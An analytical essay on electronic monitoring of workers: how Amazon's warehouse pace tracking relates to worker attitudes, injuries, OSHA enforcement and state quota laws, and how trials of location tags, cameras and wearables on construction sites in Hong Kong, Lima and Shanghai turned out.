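Two sociologists tried to measure how Amazon's American warehouse workers feel about this monitoring. Over 14 months from June 2020, they ran Facebook ads aimed at people who listed Amazon as their employer and lived near one of its warehouses. About 700 people answered a survey, and the statistical analysis uses the 558 complete responses. The sociologists also interviewed 46 workers by telephone, in English or Spanish.

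Only about a third of participants were Black, Hispanic or from other minorities, although most of Amazon's manual workers are Black or Hispanic. The sociologists weighted the survey answers to correct for this. Comments under the advertisements suggested that some workers distrusted the advertisements or were afraid to reply, which would make the sample more favourable to Amazon than the workforce is.

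Almost everyone surveyed agreed that Amazon closely tracked the speed of their work. Those who felt more closely tracked also reported more coercion, such as penalties for missing goals and compulsory overtime. Workers who reported more coercion were more likely to feel like part of the machinery. Those who felt that way were more likely to think that corporations profit at workers' expense and to want an organisation that would defend them. Among workers who reported similar levels of coercion, those who felt more closely tracked were not reliably more likely to hold these opinions. This suggests that workers object mainly to how managers use the data.

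The survey took place only once, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone who already dislikes large companies may notice more surveillance and coercion. The sociologists tried to rule this out by using the type of building each person worked in, and the main pattern held. But only a study that follows the same people over time could settle the question.

Not everyone opposed the company. Chaz, who worked in New Jersey, could pay bills on time for the first time in years and had "nothing but good things to say". The sociologists argue that Amazon is a sanctuary for people like Chaz. About 23 percent of those surveyed had no emergency savings, had missed bills in the past month and had gone without medical care because of the cost. They found the work just as alienating as the others did, but were less likely to turn against the company because of it. The explanation is plausible, but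 the evidence is rather thin, because the difference is only just statistically significant and disappears when the three hardships are analysed one at a time.

Fear explains some of the silence. Felix told the interviewers that Amazon would shut down anyone who even started to say the word "union". But of the 15 statements in the analysis, respondents agreed least with the one saying that colleagues were afraid to speak because of what the company might do. Frightened workers may not have answered, or fear may be intense among would-be organisers but rare among other workers.

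People who had worked at Amazon for more than two years were the most critical. Experience of the job may well turn people against the company, because if the angriest workers had quit, long-serving workers would more likely be less critical than newer ones. Open resistance was still rare. Interviewees mentioned a woman who tore down instructions for working faster, and workers who challenged managers at team meetings until some managers stopped holding the meetings. Workers at a warehouse on Staten Island, New York, went further and voted to form a union in 2022.

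Monitoring data make workers want a union, but they may also help Amazon prevent one. In *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions*, Rosenblum (2026) bases this accusation on internal documents that a Canadian labour board obtained.

Lorena Gonzalez, who wrote California's law on warehouse quotas, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that workers can fight this kind of management only by refusing to go faster, and that nobody can do that alone. A picker who slows down alone only risks a penalty. If everyone in the building slowed down equally, the ranking would not change, but managers would still have to explain the drop in packages handled.

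## Warehouse pace tracking and injuries

Slowing down together would protect Amazon's workers only if the pace is causing their injuries. Critics argue that managers who can see each worker's rate and idle time press the slowest to speed up. A faster worker repeats the same reach or twist more often and is more likely to lift a heavy box alone or stretch for a high shelf. Muscles and tendons that get too little rest develop strains and sprains, known as musculoskeletal disorders. Amazon reports that these disorders account for more than half of its recorded injuries. The official figures may omit injured workers who fear blame or whom first-aid staff send back to the line.

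A fast conveyor belt could cause the same injuries without anyone tracking workers' pace. To link tracking to injuries, the evidence therefore has to show both that fast, repetitive work causes injuries and that tracking is part of the reason people work so fast.

### Amazon's injury rate and everyone else's

US employers must record work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid, or that keep someone off work or off their normal job. Warehouses with at least 20 employees also send yearly totals to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which publishes them site by site. The injury rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers:

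rate = cases × 200,000 / hours worked

One hundred people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours, so a warehouse with 60 cases in 2 million hours has a rate of 6 cases per 100 full-time workers.

The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) uses these filings to compare Amazon's warehouses with all others in 2024. Unions back the center, but its figures come from the employers' own reports, so anyone can check them.

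| Injuries per 100 full-time workers, 2024 | Amazon warehouses | Other warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Injuries leading to lost days or lighter duties | 5.9 | 3.0 |

The center calls the injuries in the second row "serious", a term that covers both a packer who does easier work for two days because of a sore wrist and a picker who is off for six months with a damaged back. Most of Amazon's cases involve lighter duties. The Nation (2024) gives a light-duty rate of 5.1 per 100 workers at Amazon, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. Amazon's rate of injuries with lost days was 1.0 in 2024, lower than elsewhere. Part of the gap in the second row may therefore exist because Amazon moves injured people to easier jobs when other employers would send them home or keep them in the same job. This affects the first row less, and Amazon's rate there is still about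 two-thirds higher.

The trend also depends on which injuries are counted. Across Amazon's US warehouses and delivery stations, lost-time injuries fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 2020 and 2024, while light-duty injuries rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The combined rate fell only from about 5.9 to 5.7. Amazon publicises the lost-time rate, which it says has improved by 79 percent in its US warehouses over six years.

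Amazon's rate of all recorded injuries has fallen too. The company says the rate in its US warehouses was 16 percent lower in 2025 than in 2024, and 39 percent lower than in 2019. Applying these percentages to the earlier figures gives a rate of roughly 5.2 to 5.5 in 2025, still well above the 3.7 that other warehouses recorded in 2024. The drop since 2019 is also measured from a bad year, when Amazon's rate was 24 percent higher than in 2017, according to the Senate HELP Committee's calculations.

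Private employers' total count of injuries and illnesses also fell nationwide in 2025, for the third year in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025*. But Occupational Health & Safety's *Private Employers Report Lowest Injury and Illness Count in Federal Records* (2026) reports that respiratory illnesses fell by 67.6 percent that year, so the national total is a poor guide to what happened to strains.

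Amazon and its critics also disagree about the right comparison. Amazon prefers to be compared with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, which had 5.4 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 for all warehouses. Since Amazon employed nearly 80 percent of the people in warehouses that large, this mostly compares Amazon with itself. But a comparison with all other warehouses can include places where forklifts move whole pallets and hardly anyone picks single items. Amazon also told The Nation that competitors report their injuries under different industry codes. Amazon itself moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category in its 2021 filings.

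According to the filings, working in an Amazon warehouse is riskier than working in an average one. Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in size, equipment, products and staff, so the filings cannot be used to determine how much of the extra risk comes from tracking.

### Injuries missing from the records

Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 facilities in 42 states. Of these, 41 percent said they had been injured while working there, and 69 percent said they had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion.

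These figures are hard to reconcile with the official rate. At 6 recorded injuries per 100 workers a year, about 17 percent of workers would have had at least one after three years, and the share would take more than eight years to reach 41 percent. Some of the gap probably comes from recruitment, because people with a painful back have more reason to answer a survey about working conditions. Some comes from respondents deciding for themselves what counted as an injury, which could include strains that never needed a doctor. The rest may be injuries that Amazon should have recorded but did not.

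The Senate HELP Committee suspects that Amazon's first-aid rooms contribute to the undercounting of injuries. Most of their staff are emergency medical technicians and athletic trainers, and injuries they treat with first aid alone do not have to be recorded. A worker near St Louis slipped on a loose mat and rated her pain seven out of ten. Staff gave her ibuprofen, told her to stretch and sent her back to work. Three days later she insisted on seeing a doctor, and after four months a specialist found a dislocated joint at the base of her spine. If she had not insisted, her injury might never have been recorded.

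By early 2023, OSHA had also issued Amazon 14 citations for failing to record injuries properly at warehouses in five states, according to Audacy's *OSHA cites NY Amazon warehouse for high injury risk*. Federal prosecutors in New York said they were investigating possible fraud to hide injuries. Amazon said it strongly disagreed with OSHA's claims that the company had ignored safety standards.

If some injuries are missing from Amazon's records, its true injury rate is higher than the published one. The gap between Amazon and other warehouses would also be wider than published only if those warehouses kept better records, and there is little evidence either way.

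### Amazon's own studies of speed

The best evidence on tracking itself comes from the start of the pandemic. In March 2020, Amazon paused discipline for low speed and stopped monitoring workers' rates. It also let workers take unlimited unpaid time off until May. Injuries at its warehouses fell 40 percent below their 2019 level. Amazon set up a team called Project Soteria to find out why. Documents obtained by the Senate HELP Committee show that the team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible causes.

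The team concluded that the pause in discipline had helped reduce injuries. Idle time had risen once monitoring stopped, and the team thought this broke up long stretches of work at high speed. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for low speed. Every extra 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 percent lower likelihood of a reported injury. The number of items handled per hour and the total weight lifted were among the factors most closely linked to injuries.

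Other things also changed in March 2020, so the drop in injuries cannot be credited entirely to the pause in tracking. Workers with sore backs could stay at home, and some may have avoided the first-aid room for fear of infection. The link between warnings and injuries could also run the other way, because someone who is already hurt works more slowly and is therefore more likely to get a warning. Austin Nichols, who worked on a later Amazon review of the research, testified that Project Soteria had not controlled for other causes and disputed that pausing discipline had reduced injuries.

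Soteria's team asked Amazon to keep the pause and test more generous time off. Senior managers refused and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity. The team then calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, but only if Amazon also made major changes, including full staffing and more than six times as much unpaid time off.

In 2022 Amazon asked Core AI, a team of economists and engineers, to review Soteria's work. Contrary to Soteria, Core AI found that workers who averaged 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. It suggested that some people are both slower and more prone to injury, which it called "frailty".

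Both teams could be right, because comparing different workers can give a different result from comparing one worker at two speeds. Suppose an experienced picker has a yearly injury risk of 4 percent at 250 items an hour and 5 percent at 300, while a beginner has a risk of 8 percent at 100 items and 10 percent at 150. The experienced picker is both faster and safer than the beginner, yet each would be safer working more slowly. To find the effect of speed, researchers have to follow the same workers as their pace changes.

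Core AI did not have data tracking individuals over time, and it acknowledged that some workers may have slowed down because they were already hurt. A Pennsylvania worker told the committee that his rate fell from 212 picks an hour to 55 after a shoulder injury. Core AI also had no data on targets, so it could not test whether people get hurt while rushing to meet a high one. Its finding is therefore weak evidence that speed is harmless. It does not overturn Soteria's finding, which is still limited by the problems of spring 2020.

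In a 2021 pilot at an Amazon warehouse in Washington, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job, and musculoskeletal injuries fell by 50 percent. Their average rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300. The pilot lasted only about three months in one building, so the fall in injuries may reflect only a few cases. The committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent, although Amazon says it uses some form of job rotation.

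Another team, Project Elderwand, concluded that the risk of back injury becomes too high above 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. Pickers in robotic warehouses averaged 2,398, and at some sites the number exceeded 3,000. The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent.

That estimate looks too precise. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is itself a 19.1 percent cut, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in exact proportion to the number of picks. The team also reported that every additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which implies that 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only 3 or 4 percent. The two figures may refer to different kinds of injury, but the benefit of a limit is still very uncertain.

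Elderwand proposed software that would stop giving tasks to anyone working faster than the limit until they had rested. Amazon tried a small version and said the software could not enforce the limit, but it did not lower its targets instead. In its reply to the Senate report, Amazon called the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed". It also described Project Soteria as outdated and debunked, according to the trade source 3E.

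### Robots, busy weeks and new staff

A third internal analysis, covering 2017 to April 2022, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses, but a weak one or none in several other types of building. Robots could explain the difference. They carry tall shelves to pickers and stowers, who stand in one place. These workers walk less, but they have fewer natural pauses and repeat the same movements more often.

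Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran tested the effect of robots using data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* reports that severe injuries were 40 percent lower with robots, while less serious ones rose sharply. Severe injuries include broken bones and traumatic falls, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). This pattern is consistent with work that involves less walking and more repetition. Comparing Amazon's sites with one another removes many of the differences between Amazon and other companies. But the study examined robots rather than tracking, and because robots tend to bring higher targets, it cannot separate the effect of the robots from that of the targets.

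Simpler comparisons of Amazon's robotic sites with its other sites give conflicting results. OnLabor cites a Strategic Organizing Center finding that serious injuries were 54 percent more common at the robotic sites in 2019. Amazon says that recorded injuries and lost-time injuries were both less common at its robotic sites in 2022. The two comparisons use different years and definitions of injury. The center's "serious" injuries include those that lead to light duty, and more repetitive work would be expected to increase these. Neither comparison adjusts for other differences between the buildings that got robots and those that did not.

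Busy weeks are another test, because the volume of work jumps while the building and equipment stay the same. Amazon recorded 1,032 injuries that led to lost days or lighter duties in the week of its July 2024 Prime Day sale, up from 770 the week before. The year's highest weekly total was 1,043, in the week of Cyber Monday. People also work more hours during sales, which can raise injury counts. But according to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon's internal reports show that the injury rate also peaks in these weeks, so longer hours cannot fully explain the increase.

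Fatigue and inexperience could still explain much of it. Amazon requires overtime and brings in extra staff at these times. It filled only 71 percent of its hiring needs for Prime Day in 2021, which left more work for everyone else. When injuries rose in 2021, Amazon attributed this to the need to train many new employees, according to The Verge's *Amazon workers made up almost half of all warehouse injuries last year*. Inexperience is a risk, and Amazon concluded from a later pilot that more frequent safety meetings reduced musculoskeletal injuries among workers in their first six months. But if people quit because the work is too fast, some of the injuries among their replacements are also a result of the pace.

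### The ergonomics cases

OSHA has no specific rule on repetitive work, so inspectors rely on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. In January 2023, OSHA used the clause to cite Amazon for ergonomic hazards at warehouses in Florida, Illinois and New York. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers* describes this as the agency's largest enforcement effort on ergonomics. That August, OSHA cited a New Jersey warehouse for similar hazards and criticised its medical care, according to OSHA's *Federal inspectors again find ergonomic hazards, inadequate medical care* (2023).

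Inspectors recommended fewer repetitions and more rest breaks, much as Amazon's own teams had, but the fines gave the company little reason to follow this advice. The Senate HELP Committee counted more than 50 violations in OSHA's citations to Amazon over two years, with proposed penalties totaling less than $300,000, an average of under $6,000 per violation.

In December 2024 the Labor Department settled its ergonomics cases with Amazon. The company agreed to pay $145,000 and to adopt ergonomic measures across the US warehouses that OSHA covers. Amazon's recorded injury rate fell 16 percent in 2025, the first full year after the settlement. But the rate had already been falling, and the agreement covered so many warehouses at once that there is no obvious comparison group.

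Washington State, which runs its own safety inspections, issued four citations to Amazon for unsafe conditions between 2021 and 2022 and accused the company of knowingly putting workers at risk. Amazon appealed, and the case went to trial in 2023. The Senate investigators learned of Projects Soteria and Elderwand from an Amazon employee's testimony at the trial. In 2024 the agency that heard the appeal overturned the citations, and the state said it planned to challenge the decision.

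In August 2026 the federal safety agency OSHA extended its special inspection programme for warehouses by five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026).

### Quota laws

Several states regulate the targets themselves. California's law, which took effect in 2022, was the first. It requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what quota they have to meet and what discipline they may face for missing it. Workers can also ask for their own recent speed data. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. For example, they may not enforce a stowing target that workers can meet only by skipping a required step stool.

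The Senate HELP Committee counted four states with disclosure laws by December 2024 and recommended a similar federal law. Its bill would also require employers to explain how they set and monitor quotas, and would direct OSHA to write an ergonomics standard.

These laws require employers to disclose their quotas, but Amazon says it has no fixed ones. California's Labor Commissioner rejected that defence in June 2024 and fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses, far more than OSHA's proposed penalties for two years of violations. Amazon appealed.

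New York passed a law on warehouse quotas in 2022 and a law on warehouse injuries in 2024. Under the second law, large warehouse operators must hire experts to assess injury risk, and must carry out their recommendations and train staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Amazon warehouses at forefront of worker safety legal push* (2025). Before that law took effect, the governor and legislators agreed to loosen the definition of a qualified expert, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Offers Model on Amazon Warehouse Safety if Law Survives* (2025). The change makes compliance easier but may weaken the assessments.

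Workers at JFK8, the unionised warehouse on Staten Island, say little has changed. Wajdy Bzezi spent his shifts grabbing items from a metal shelf until one morning in 2024 he could not open his hand. He was off work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* tells his story and reports workers' claims that Amazon sidestepped one of the state's laws and ignored the other. The foundation supports the union's campaign.

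In October 2026 a coalition of unions and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate alleged safety violations at Amazon, according to Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The department opened an investigation of Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in early November.

Apparently no study has yet tested whether quota laws have reduced injuries. One would be fairly easy to do, because OSHA publishes each warehouse's injury figures and the laws took effect at different times. Amazon's sites in states without such a law could serve as the control group. *Fighting for Safe Work*, by NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights, cites evidence that redesigning jobs, including cutting repetitions, reduces musculoskeletal injuries. A law that only requires employers to put the target in writing may not cut repetitions,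 so before comparing injuries, researchers would need to check whether the targets fell.

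## Location tags, cameras and wearables on construction sites

Amazon's pickers repeat the same few movements at a fixed station, and a scanner records most of them, while a building site keeps changing. A floor with an open edge on Monday may have walls by Friday, and the area under a crane's loads shifts as the building rises.

The people on a site also work for many different firms. *Do construction workers accept automated monitoring?* (Lee, 2012), a doctoral thesis on Hong Kong, describes how main contractors hire subcontractors, who often hire others, sometimes without the main contractor's knowledge. The company that installs a camera therefore often doesn't employ the people it films. Many workers are on site only while their trade is needed, so a bricklayer may leave before anyone has explained what the footage is for.

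Construction sites have more varied hazards than warehouses. The Development Bureau's *Accident Rates for Public Works Contracts and the Construction Industry* breaks down the 189 accidents on Hong Kong's public works in 2025. Slips and trips on level ground caused 46, lifting and carrying 24, hand tools 21, moving or falling objects 18, and falls from height 16. Working machinery caused only nine, but accidents with machines can be fatal. The South China Morning Post reported the death of a dump truck driver whose head was crushed between the truck and an excavator.

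### What the devices can detect

A location tag in a helmet or armband sends a radio signal to receivers around the site, and software estimates where the tag is. *S-Helmet*, by Cao, reports tests of a Hong Kong helmet in which the average error was 0.6 metres, the maximum was 3.2 metres, and 7 percent of the signals were lost. An error of 0.6 metres hardly matters for finding an injured worker in a basement, but an error of 3.2 metres can show a worker on the wrong side of a guard rail. The tag also cannot show whether its wearer has clipped on a harness.

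Cameras with image-recognition software can detect a worker without a helmet or a person standing behind an excavator, but new walls and scaffolding often block their view. Wearable sensors measure workers' bodies. The Hong Kong Housing Authority (2024) describes helmets that send each worker's temperature, heart rate and location to a central server. A high heart rate may mean either that a worker has heat stress or that they have just carried a bag of cement upstairs. The same readings can reveal an illness unrelated to the job.

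### Tracking workers on a housing project in Lima

In August and September 2021, researchers used Bluetooth to track workers on a housing project in Lima, Peru, with 19 storeys and five underground levels. They wanted to measure productivity from the time crews spent in each area. Workers wore beacons that sent a signal every second to four receivers, and managers could see their locations on a web page. Each crew took part for two weeks, starting with the one that installed formwork, the moulds for wet concrete.

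Participation was voluntary, and 26 of the 105 workers invited refused. The researchers surveyed the others after one week and again after two, then sorted the 115 completed questionnaires into two groups by how similar the answers were. Supporters made up 37 percent. The researchers described the other 63 percent as accepting the system with reservations, which may overstate their support. Their average answer to questions about wanting such systems in future was 2.62, on a scale where 2 meant "disagree" and 3 meant "agree". The 37 percent excludes everyone who refused the tag or the questionnaire, and represents an average of about 21 supportive questionnaires per survey from the 105 workers invited.

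After the first week, workers who found the system useful liked it more, and those who found it stressful liked it less. After the second week, only worry about privacy was still reliably linked to their attitude. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on privacy worries scored about 0.64 standard deviations lower on attitude. The privacy questions covered how comfortable workers were with the company knowing their position, the time they spent with colleagues and the time they spent outside their work area, so worry about privacy was probably close to worry about having their breaks counted.

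In interviews, 11 workers described how their views had changed. Some had feared that the company was looking for people to dismiss, but this fear faded. Others welcomed a system that would expose colleagues who napped in the toilets. The surveys, however, don't show an overall shift towards support for the tracking. Of the 49 workers whose answers can be compared from one week to the next, six moved from reservations to support and six moved the other way.

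With at most 60 answers a week, some of the change in what mattered to workers may be due to chance. Two weeks is also too short to show how people behave once wearing a tag is routine. The researchers reported that workers became more cautious about where they went and whom they talked to, but did not measure this.

### Workers' views and managers' views

For a thesis, Lee asked 73 Hong Kong workers, two-thirds of them general labourers, whether they would accept a camera system, avoid it, or encourage colleagues to tamper with it. Workers who identified with the main contractor and felt committed to it were more willing to accept cameras, even though a subcontractor employed them. This suggests that workers' trust in the firm monitoring them matters, and a worker who stays for three weeks has little time to develop that trust.

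Lee was also surprised that workers who rated monitoring as more appropriate were less willing to accept it. The questionnaire may explain part of this, since one of the four items behind that rating was about whether people work more efficiently on sites with cameras. A worker could firmly agree that they do and not want cameras for that reason. Believing that cameras were there to protect workers did not measurably change the pattern.

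Lee had expected builders to mind monitoring less than office staff do, because neighbours and foremen can already see them at work. The Lima results are evidence against this, at least for tags that record a worker's location all day. Lee's interviewers reached the workers through subcontractors' managers and questioned them face to face, so some may have been reluctant to admit they would avoid the cameras. The workers also described what they intended to do, not what they had done.

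Surveys of the wider industry report more favourable attitudes. *Are You Ready to be Monitored at Work?* (Yiu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 236 people in a range of professional roles in New Zealand construction, two-thirds of whom had never experienced monitoring on a site. They were generally positive and expected fewer accidents and faster help in emergencies, but most did not want employers to use the data in performance reviews that affect pay. Stress and mental health were not among their main concerns, whereas stress was the strongest influence on attitudes in the first week at Lima. People who have never worn a tag may underestimate the stress of wearing one, though the two studies also differ in country and in who responded.

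Daniel, Nwankwo and colleagues interviewed 20 UK construction professionals in 2024 for *An Exploratory Study into UK Construction Industry Response*. The interviewees described resistance to digital safety tools, much of it from clients and firms put off by cost, device reliability or data security. They also mentioned fears about job security. The interviews are not direct evidence of how labourers respond, because the interviewees were professionals describing the industry.

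### Warnings near danger zones

Field trials give better evidence of behaviour. *A field experiment of workers' responses to proximity warnings* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested a system in Shanghai that tracks workers' locations and warns them when they approach a hazard marked on a digital model of the site. Over 17 working days, 72 workers received 5,391 warnings, about 4.4 each per day.

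For each warning, the researchers measured how long the worker kept approaching the hazard and how much closer they got, and compared these figures with limits of two seconds and two metres. Workers responded actively, especially in high-risk areas, and carpenters took longer to respond than ironworkers. But these measurements can't distinguish workers who heeded the warning from those whose path was already leading away. Location errors also matter at this scale. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers two metres in about a second and a half, and an error as large as the worst in the S-Helmet tests would exceed the two-metre limit by itself.

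*Aging and safety performance* (Yin, 2016), another Shanghai field study, used data from the same system. Older workers generally entered danger zones more often and took longer to respond, although workers aged 31 to 40 had the worst record of any age group. Yin attributes the older workers' results mainly to declining physical abilities and suggests giving them less dangerous jobs. That could protect them, but they could also lose work, and employers would be using data from tags meant to prevent accidents to decide who gets which job.

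In Hong Kong, researchers combined the location system with behaviour-based safety, a method in which managers observe how people work and give them feedback. *Proactive behavior-based safety management for construction safety improvement* (2015) describes a pilot on one site, where a safety index rose by 36.07 percent for one team and 44.70 percent for another. What such a rise means depends on the starting value. If the index were the percentage of safe actions, a 36 percent rise from 50 would cut unsafe actions from 50 to 32 percent, while the same rise from 70 would cut them from 30 to about 5 percent.

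The published summaries of these trials give no results from after the warnings or feedback stopped. The gains might last, as they did for three months after coaching ended in the NIOSH trial of truck cameras, or they might be due to reactivity. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, whose researchers developed the system, says more than ten projects tried it between 2014 and 2016 and all users were satisfied. It names clients and contractors among those users, but not the workers who wore the tags.

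### Accidents under Hong Kong's Smart Site Safety System

After running pilots, Hong Kong's government has since February 2023 required public works contracts worth more than HK$30 million to use the Smart Site Safety System, a package of sensors, cameras and alarms connected to a central platform. According to the Development Bureau's *LCQ13*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2026, the package monitors dangerous activities such as lifting, work in confined spaces and the use of mobile machinery. Since July 2024, many private projects above the same value have also needed alarms on cranes and mobile plant.

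According to the public broadcaster RTHK (2026), the accident rate fell by roughly 20 percent between 2023 and 2025, and Bernadette Linn, the development secretary, said this was largely due to the system. The bureau's own figures make her explanation hard to accept.

| Year | Public works: accidents per 1,000 workers | Whole industry: accidents per 1,000 workers | Whole industry: fatal accidents per 1,000 workers |
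|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10.5 | 34.5 | 0.11 |
| 2019 | 6.7 | 29.0 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 5.7 | 29.1 | 0.16 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 27.6 | 0.17 |
| 2024 | 5.8 | 24.8 | 0.11 |
| 2025 | 4.8 | 21.3 | 0.18 |

The bureau calculates the public works rate from hours worked and takes the industry rate from other statistics, so the changes are easier to compare than the levels. From 2022, the last full year before the requirement, to 2025, the rate fell by 16 percent on public works and by 27 percent across the industry. The period from 2022 to 2024 is a better test because use on private sites was low, as Linn admitted in 2024, according to The Standard's *Carrots and sticks set in smart site system push*. In that period the industry's rate fell by 15 percent, while the rate on public works, where the system was compulsory, rose slightly.

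Measured from 2023, the figure for public works fell 26 percent, compared with 23 percent for the industry. That starting point favors public works, because 2023 was a worse year for them than the years on either side, so some improvement was likely anyway. Their largest drop, from 11.6 to 6.7 in a single year, came in 2019, well before the requirement.

This doesn't prove that the system fails, because public sites already had far fewer accidents and so had less room to improve, and a new requirement may take years to show an effect as old contracts finish. The industry's rate has also fallen faster since 2022 than it did before. But the government was taking other steps in the same years, and the Office of The Ombudsman (2025), a watchdog on public administration, mentions measures aimed at approved contractors with poor safety records.

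Alarms on cranes and excavators should affect deaths most, but the fatal accident rate was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2022. The numbers are small and vary from year to year, with a dip in 2024. On public works, injuries led to 42.2 lost working days per 100,000 hours worked in 2025, about the same as in 2022 (41.3), although there were fewer accidents per hour. The decline may have been mostly in minor accidents.

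A fairer test would compare injuries on private projects just above and just below the HK$30 million threshold, before and after the rule took effect in 2024. Only the projects above the threshold have needed the alarms.

Claims from single sites are even weaker. Lam, in *Sun Hung Kai Properties' use of 'smart helmets' for construction workers*, reports that the helmets cut accidents at one of the developer's sites, but a subsidiary of the developer designed them.

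### Why accurate detection is not enough

Suppose software checks 1,000 heads a day on a site where 20 people have taken off their helmets. It catches 95 percent of the bare heads and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. Supervisors who acted on every alert would approach 19 workers without helmets and about 20 with them, even though few suppliers would call the software inaccurate.

Even perfect detection of bare heads could prevent only a few accidents. Hong Kong's public works recorded failure to use a helmet as a factor in two accidents in 2024 and two in 2025. Lapses of attention, which cameras can't detect, were a factor in 82 accidents in 2025. Helmets mostly limit injuries rather than prevent accidents, so head injuries would be a better measure of success. Skull and scalp injuries fell from 14 in 2023 to nine in 2024 and one in 2025. The drop is too large to be ordinary chance,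 but it is less convincing because it is the most striking change among more than two dozen body parts. Better helmets could also have caused it as easily as cameras.

Slips on level ground, manual lifting and hand tools caused 91 of the 189 accidents in 2025, and alarms on cranes and excavators cannot prevent these accidents. The system could therefore save lives without changing the total much, and a fall in the total could have other causes.

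### From safety to progress

Equipment that contractors install for safety also records the work's progress. A senior Hong Kong official praised the 4S safety system for "facilitating efficient management of construction progress", according to The Standard's *Builders face push to toe 4S safety and modular line*. The Development Bureau now requires supervisory staff on public works to wear body cameras during inspections, and lists monitoring progress, safety and quality among the cameras' uses.

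Lee's thesis describes an early case of managers acting on such footage. Cameras on a Hong Kong site recorded workers adding water to freshly poured concrete to make it easier to flatten, and managers stepped in immediately. They had good reason to, since extra water weakens concrete. But the footage showed poor work rather than unsafe work, and workers who agree to safety checks have not necessarily agreed to checks on the quality of their work.

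In Lima, researchers installed tags to measure productivity, but workers came to value them mainly because a colleague could find them after an accident. The researchers then advised companies to use this belief to win workers' acceptance, and to promise not to evaluate individuals. If a company breaks that promise, workers will have agreed to a safety device that is also used to evaluate them. The researchers also said that the system should not be compulsory, and that workers' agreement is never entirely voluntary when an employer asks.

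Workers find it harder to refuse a sensor inside a helmet, because the helmet is compulsory. The Star's *Smart helmets, wristbands for construction workers* (2023) reports that when Hong Kong's second-largest public housing provider planned helmets and wristbands that track health, the union leader Wong Ping asked the authorities to make them voluntary. Unions do not oppose all such technology. After the dump truck driver's death, labour representatives called for cameras and sensors on excavators that could warn the operator or stop the machine. Such sensors can protect nearby workers without recording their heart rates.

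Yiu and colleagues recommend setting the purpose of monitoring at the start and keeping to it. They advise against examining individuals' data, tracking people outside the site and putting apps on workers' own phones. They also recommend that workers leave the devices on site to charge instead of taking them home.

Hong Kong's construction industry is moving towards keeping records on individual workers. The South China Morning Post reported that contractors planned a points-based app to keep records of workers who broke safety rules. An insider said the aim was not to punish anyone. Under a recording scheme the industry has since adopted, workers receive praise for good behaviour, while those with poor records are sent to safety courses in their free time. If contractors share these records, workers can't leave a bad one behind by changing sites, whereas truckers and van drivers often can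 by changing employers.

### How often workers avoid the devices

In June 2026, a legislator cited reports that many Hong Kong workers refuse smart helmets and look for ways to evade monitoring. The Development Bureau replied that this was "not common" but gave no figures. Its accident records have one related category, making safety devices inoperative, which was a factor in two of the 189 accidents on public works in 2025. That category can include disabling ordinary machine guards, and it excludes workers who avoided a device without getting hurt.

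When the New Zealand researchers tried GPS trackers on a building site, some workers did not carry them as instructed at the start of work, and some devices were reported lost by the end. The site manager struggled to run the trial. The workers may have been avoiding the trackers, but forgetfulness would leave the same gaps in the data. Some of the Lima workers had a different reason, finding the armbands uncomfortable or worrying that the beacons would fall off and break.

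Contractors, too, could benefit from installing devices that nobody uses, because Hong Kong gives labels to sites that use the safety system properly and officials look more closely at sites without one. In response, the government carries out surprise inspections and can withdraw a site's label. By August 2026, about 80 percent of the city's construction sites had installed the devices, but only 60 percent of those had earned the label.

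## Experiments on trust, effort and rule-breaking under electronic monitoring

Hong Kong's accident figures don't isolate the effect of site cameras, because the government changed several things at once. Controlled studies avoid this problem by using comparison groups, ideally assigned at random. But they are less realistic, since many participants are students who do a small task for a few minutes.

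### Averages from dozens of studies

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 results from 70 separate samples. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) found no link between monitoring and performance. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covers 17,512 people and breaks the results down by type of monitoring.

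Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. Counterproductive behaviour includes deliberately working slowly, wasting the employer's resources or humiliating colleagues.

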